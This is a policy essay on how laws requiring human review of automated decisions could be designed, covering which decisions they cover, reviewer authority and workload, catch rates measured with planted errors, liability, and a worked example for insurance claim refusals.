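Colorado's law describes a proper review in detail but doesn't require anyone to find out whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Lawmakers who want a requirement to work in hospitals, benefit offices or courts have to decide what it covers, when the reviewer acts, what the reviewer needs, how a regulator checks the result, and who is liable when review fails.

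### Which decisions the duty covers

What a requirement should cover depends on why lawmakers want a person involved in the decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) urge them to state that reason openly. A person might correct errors, give reasons, treat the decision subject with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down, and each role calls for different powers. For example, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains a decision only has to understand it.

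Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers and firms to state even the purposes they may be reluctant to admit, such as preserving a job or having an employee to blame. If a rule meant to save jobs is presented as a way to improve accuracy, nobody will consider other ways to improve accuracy, such as a stricter standard for the software.

If a requirement is meant to prevent serious harm, the four criteria for a critical sector (severity, irreversibility, no exit and dependence) can determine which decisions it covers. In health insurance, it would cover the refusal of a hospital stay but probably not the refusal of a $350 blood test. Approvals can stay automatic, as they can under California's SB 1120.

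The duty should also cover simple software. PxDx used a list and Robodebt used an average, so a law limited to machine learning would not have covered either. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts fixed rules as automated decision-making. It also proposes that deployers treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Applicants would then not have to argue about how much a score affected the decision.

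### When the person acts

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concerns software security, but its criteria transfer well to other fields. They are how much harm a wrong action would do, whether someone can undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. If an action is harmful or hard to undo, and there is time to review it, a person should approve it in advance. If the system has to act faster than anyone can review, and its actions are easy to undo or check, a person should instead set limits beforehand, be able to stop the system, and audit a sample of its actions afterwards. Changes to the system's rules always need a human decision.

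Applied to critical sectors, these criteria suggest roughly the following:

| Decision | The person's role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a hospital stay | Approves each refusal before it takes effect | The patient may lose the chance of treatment |
| Refusing a small bill after treatment | Hears appeals and checks a sample | A refund undoes most of the harm |
| Stopping a welfare payment | Hears the claimant before the payment stops | Back pay does not reverse an eviction |
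| Rejecting a job applicant | Checks a sample of rejections before the employer fills the post | A later appeal cannot win the job back |
| Jailing a defendant before trial | Decides, with the software's prediction as one input | Nobody can give back lost liberty, and the judgment is partly moral |
| Disconnecting a faulty power line | Sets limits and tests the system in advance | A person is too slow |

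Checking a sample is the cheapest of these roles, but EDPS warns of its limits. Reviewers usually find errors only after the harm has occurred, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no help. Sampling therefore works best where losses can be refunded. The deployer can make it more useful by checking a larger share of cases where the system's confidence is low or the stakes are higher.

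An appeal helps only if the person appealing knows what to dispute. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made this point in a comment on Colorado's draft rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A rejected applicant who hears that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who hears that the system recorded four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve can check the record or argue that the employer misapplied the requirement. Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending. For a welfare claimant, this could mean payments continue until someone has heard the appeal.

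### What the reviewer needs

Two proposals from October 2026 set out what gives a person real control over an AI system. One is a paper on civil liability in Spain and France by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta of the Universidad Central del Este. Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), lists four conditions for effective control: access to relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and the power to intervene.

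Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, names three tests in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. They are controllability, authority and contestability. If an arrangement fails any of them, the human in the loop may only hide the fact that the machine decides. An override button gives little assurance if the reviewer doesn't understand it, has no time to use it, or has a manager who discourages its use.

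Both lists cover the reviewer, but contestability concerns the decision subject, who has to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge the decision, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. Silva Urdaneta leaves this out because liability depends on who controlled the decision. A statute needs to cover both the reviewer and the decision subject, since even a well-informed reviewer will lack facts that only the patient knows.

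Poland's job centres show how an employer can take away authority that reviewers have on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override its decisions, but they were overworked and undertrained, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

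Pressure can also come from outside the employer. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that doctors make the decision, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. A law that gives doctors the power to override the score would change little unless it also protected them when they did so.

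Regulators of trains, reactors and medical devices have long experience of designing work around people's limits. Crootof and colleagues describe what three American agencies require or recommend:

| Regulator | Interface | Training | Staffing and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Railroad Administration | No more than seven colours, urgent information in the centre of view, warnings that match the level of risk | Includes training to reduce fatigue | Fatigue plans, hazard logs, written assumptions about how people will perform |
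| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A control room that follows current research on human performance, with 563 pages of guidance | Part of a programme that applicants must set up to improve plant procedures | Emergency procedures and crisis management |
| Food and Drug Administration | Tests of whether the intended users can operate certain devices effectively | Counts as a way to reduce risk | Attention to where people use the device, including noise and poor light |

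The railway rules also require designers of systems that stop a train automatically to keep the driver "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that the driver doesn't lose track of what the train is doing. Designers must write down their assumptions about human performance so that somebody can later compare them with experience. Under a similar rule, an insurer would have to state that it expects a doctor to catch, say, 80% of wrong refusals in six minutes, and a regulator could then test that assumption.

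These regimes are expensive, and they exist because failures kill people. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may be unjustified where the consequences are milder, and that other remedies, such as audits or performance standards, will sometimes work better than a human in the loop. Some of the systems these agencies regulate are also not automated. Still, the agencies' approach is much more promising than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it treats poor attention as a design fault.

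Some low-cost features are easy to apply to claims review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes outputs known to be wrong, and requiring a written reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement needs a written reason, agreeing is always less work.

A more popular idea is to make reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this a condition of effective review. But *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports a randomised trial, published in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to zero. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small and tested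 a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. It doesn't show that judging first is harmful in general, but it is a good reason to let deployers test the method before a law imposes it on everyone.

### How a regulator checks the result

The heart-sound trial also shows why a regulator can't rely on reviewers to report a failing system. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI got worse, but only 12.5% of them mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly. Someone therefore has to measure the system's errors separately.

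Airport security offers a way to measure how well human reviewers perform. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted or missed one. The EDPS recommends this mainly because it keeps people alert. It also shows what share of the inserted weapons screeners catch, and a catch rate is the figure most obviously missing from public evidence on human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes the same test for people who supervise AI agents, along with records of how long they spend on each approval and how often they override the agents.

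Planted errors can test only for failures that somebody has thought of. A regulator could partly solve this by taking test cases from real refusals that outside reviewers overturned, with the patients' details changed. The reviewers being tested must not be able to recognise these cases, and no letter should go out based on one.

Agreement rates are easier to collect but hard to interpret. EDPS cites an audit that found police officers in Spain followed the recommendation of VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Inspectors would have to reassess a sample of those cases to find out whether the officers should have disagreed more often.

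### Who pays when review fails

Reviewers should rarely be held liable, since they rarely control the conditions of their work. A court following Silva Urdaneta's approach, as Legal Theory Blog presents it, would ask who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions. According to ProPublica, Cigna's managers chose the list and scored doctors on speed, so they had most of the control. The deployer wouldn't automatically be liable, though. A developer who had concealed a defect might be responsible, and a reviewer who had time and information but didn't use them could still be at fault.

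A patient who sues must also show that poor review caused the loss, which is difficult when a proper review might have missed the error too. Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court compensates the claimant for the opportunity they lost. If a wrongful refusal cost a patient $10,000 and proper review catches 80% of such errors, the patient lost an 80% chance of avoiding the loss, which is worth $8,000. Courts could base that percentage on how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

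Most patients will never sue, so the state also needs its own penalties, which should fall on the deployer as a whole. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it divided duties between a system's developer and its user, so nobody was really responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that a named owner, independent of the team that builds or runs the models, answer for the outcome. At an insurer, that owner could be a senior executive who must approve every addition to a list like PxDx.

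### A worked design for insurance refusals

The following design and its figures are invented. The hypothetical insurer's software again flags 200,000 claims a year for refusal, 10,000 of them wrongly, but each claim is now for care worth $2,000. The law has six parts:

- A doctor opens the patient's file before each refusal takes effect. Approvals remain automatic.
- No doctor reviews more than 80 flagged claims a day. If the insurer has too few doctors, it must pay the claims they don't reach in time.
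- The regulator plants 60 test errors a year in each doctor's queue.
- The insurer publishes its rates of refusal, override and reversal on appeal, together with the catch rate.
- Each refusal gives the specific reason and a simple way to appeal to a different doctor.
- A named executive approves every change to the software's criteria.

At six minutes each, 200,000 reviews take 20,000 hours. A full-time doctor who reviews for 1,600 hours a year can handle 16,000 claims, so the insurer needs about 12.5 doctors. At $60 an hour they cost $1.2 million, or $6 per claim.

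The workload limit applies to the whole day rather than to each claim. A rule that every review must last six minutes would encourage doctors to leave simple files open while they did something else, and would give them no extra time for complicated ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that when reviewers reach capacity, the deployer should slow the system down or hire more people. An insurer that hoped to avoid paying would benefit from delay, so the invented law makes it pay the claims its doctors don't have time to review. If the software began to flag 250,000 claims, the insurer would have to hire about three more doctors or pay the 50,000 claims that its current doctors couldn't review.

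If a doctor catches 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 10 percentage points, so the doctor's true catch rate probably lies between 70% and 90%. With a pass mark of 42, a doctor who really catches 80% would fail about 2% of the time, and one who really catches 60% would pass about 7% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide who needs more training but a poor basis for dismissing anyone. About 750 tests across all the doctors would measure the insurer's own catch rate to within about 3 points, which is precise enough for a fine. Those tests would take only about 75 hours of the doctors' time.

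A published override rate is much easier to game than a catch rate. Compare careful doctors, who overturn 80% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones, with doctors who overturn refusals at random to look independent:

| | Careful doctors | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 8,000 of 10,000 | 590 of 10,000 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 3,800 of 190,000 | 11,210 of 190,000 |
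| Published override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Catch rate on planted errors | 80% | 6% |

The two groups have the same override rate and differ only in their results on the planted errors. But a doctor could also score well on planted errors by overturning nearly everything, so the regulator needs independent doctors to reassess a sample of real overrides. The careful doctors easily meet the break-even condition for review.

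Careful review would leave 188,200 refusals, including 2,000 wrong ones. If 5% of those patients used the simpler appeal, the insurer would get about 9,400 appeals. Handling them at half an hour each would take about 4,700 hours and require three more doctors. At the $1,000 per appeal assumed in the earlier cost calculation, they would cost $9.4 million, almost eight times as much as the reviews. An easy appeal therefore has to be a quick second look by another doctor, with a full outside review only for patients who still disagree.

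The doctors' wages are a small part of what the law costs this insurer. It also pays $16 million for the 8,000 refusals that doctors rightly overturn, but it owed that money anyway. The $7.6 million for the 3,800 refusals they wrongly overturn is a real loss, which policyholders would probably bear through higher premiums. If we leave appeals aside, an insurer that skimmed would save all of this, almost $25 million a year. The fine needed to deter skimming would be nearly $250 million if an occasional inspection caught it one time in ten, but only about $27.5 million if planted errors caught it nine times in ten.

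### Where nobody can approve each decision

When a tree falls on a power line, protection equipment has to detect the fault and disconnect the line in a fraction of a second. If an engineer had to approve each disconnection, the approval would come too late to prevent damage. Drivers of partly self-driving cars are also too slow to take over in most emergencies, and they stop paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. EDPS notes that the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone at the time.

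In such settings the law can move the human decision earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls the result an action envelope, in which an accountable person decides what the machine may do by itself and within what bounds. For grid protection, engineers would set the conditions for disconnecting a line, test the equipment against simulated faults, and examine the records after each event. An operator could reconnect the line afterwards, so a needless disconnection usually does limited damage. A decision to cut power to a whole district for hours leaves time for review and could still require a person's approval.

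New international rules for driverless vehicles work in much the same way. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted them in June. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, demonstrate their vehicles' safety in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after launch. The vehicles must record safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules protect passengers and pedestrians without requiring a person to approve each turn or lane change.

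Lawmakers should take care when requiring a shutdown function, because stopping is not always safe. A car that halts in the fast lane creates a new danger, and a power line with its protection switched off is more dangerous than one with imperfect protection. Crootof and colleagues recommend designing a safe way to fail, and note that when time is very short, an automatic response may be safer than handing control to a person. A law should therefore require a tested safe state. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that operators should practise halting the system and log how long it takes.

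However, the exemption should apply only where waiting for a person would cause harm. Insurers also value fast decisions, but a patient's claim can nearly always wait six minutes.

### Prescribing a process or an outcome

A law can prescribe what reviewers do, such as opening every file, or what they achieve, such as catching 80% of planted errors. The American railway rules mostly prescribe process, down to the number of colours on a screen. The driverless vehicle rules leave manufacturers more freedom. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they use a "safety case", a structured argument from the manufacturer, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs confirm that the drafts relied more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

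Process rules are easy to inspect, and firms know in advance whether they comply. But a reviewer may be able to satisfy one by opening a file without reading it, and a detailed procedure may be out of date within a few years. An outcome rule lets the insurer in the example try better methods, such as having doctors concentrate on the claims where the software is least sure. But someone still has to judge which decisions were right. Independent doctors can often agree on whether a scan was necessary, but experts are less likely to agree on whether a judge showed enough mercy.

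A safety case spares the regulator from choosing a single number, but it works only if the regulator has the skill to evaluate it. A small state insurance department could struggle to find a flaw in an argument written by a large insurer's specialists. Crick reports that the British parliamentary committee on human rights has recommended an independent statutory body and prior approval for high-risk systems. Such a body could employ the necessary experts, although smaller countries and most American states would have to share one.

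The choice between an outcome rule and a process rule should depend on the purpose of review. Accuracy is measurable, so an outcome rule suits it. People may be owed a hearing or a specific reason for a refusal even if it doesn't change the result, and only a process rule can guarantee that. Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone can properly verify whether a person in the loop protects something as contested as fairness. Their doubt is a reason not to rely on outcomes alone, but it also means that a process designed to protect fairness may fail unnoticed.

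### Giving workers a say in the design

Reviewers know better than legislators when a workload makes careful review impossible, and workers know how the software that manages them behaves. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want employers to negotiate with both. They argue that telling staff about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining must cover whether and how an employer introduces it. They also call for independent human review and want employers to remain responsible for software they buy. Their immediate target is the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law that a senior commissioner hopes the European Commission will adopt in early December 2026.

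Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This suggests that participation need not reduce those gains, but three firms is a very small sample. The experiment also tested consultation rather than bargaining, so it only indirectly supports the stronger demand to bargain.

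In insurance, worker representation leaves out patients, because the union represents only the doctors and nurses who review claims. Both groups want reviewers to have manageable workloads, but they may disagree about replacing reviewers with better software, and a union trying to protect jobs could claim to be protecting accuracy. Patients' representatives would therefore also need seats when an insurer sets its criteria. Published catch rates would make it harder for either side to exaggerate what reviewers achieve.

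### Cost, gaming and obsolescence

When reviewing a $2,000 refusal costs $6, cost is a weak objection. It is a stronger one for small deployers, which have to pay for software, training and test cases however few decisions they make. A regulator could supply the test cases, and several small insurers could share reviewers. Some firms may also gain from giving staff more authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which human-centred workplaces raise profits if enough of the workforce has skills that AI can enhance. In that model, firms still invest too little, partly because trained workers take their skills to other employers. The evidence on authority is thin, since only 14 of the 120 studies the paper reviewed dealt with who gets to decide.

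Firms will also try to game whatever a regulator measures. They might warn doctors about planted errors, or assign their best doctors to the queues most likely to contain them. Planting errors in every queue without the insurer's knowledge would make both tactics harder. Auditors can also become too friendly with the firms they audit. EDPS summarises a proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or self-interested. The proposal includes limited terms or rotation for auditors, and publication of the results of human oversight tests.

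A more basic objection is that a law might demand something people can't do. Harvard JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law journal, argues that if a regulator requires a task no human can reliably perform, merely running the system becomes a breach of duty, and the reviewer becomes a "liability sponge" for its defects. This objection is persuasive against a duty to catch every error, but much less so against a required catch rate that ordinary doctors have already achieved in a trial, with penalties that fall on the insurer.

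Such a trial could run before the law applies to everyone. Suppose an insurer randomly assigned half its flagged claims to the new process and half to its old, hurried one, and independent doctors re-reviewed 1,000 refusals from each half. On the invented figures, about 5% of the old refusals and 1% of the new ones would be wrong, and samples of this size would measure the difference to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the difference were close to zero, lawmakers could change the design before thousands of insurers and hospitals adopted it.

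Even a design that passes its trial may become obsolete as the software improves. If wrong refusals fell from 5% of flagged claims to 1%, the careful doctors in the example would add more errors than they removed. A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would force lawmakers to look at the new figures. It would also give insurers a deadline for lobbying lawmakers to let the whole law expire.

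Lawmakers could limit that risk by setting an expiry date only for the duty to review every refusal, and by having an independent body publish the error rates a year before that date. The rights to specific reasons and to an appeal should not expire, because they don't depend on doctors being more accurate than the software.
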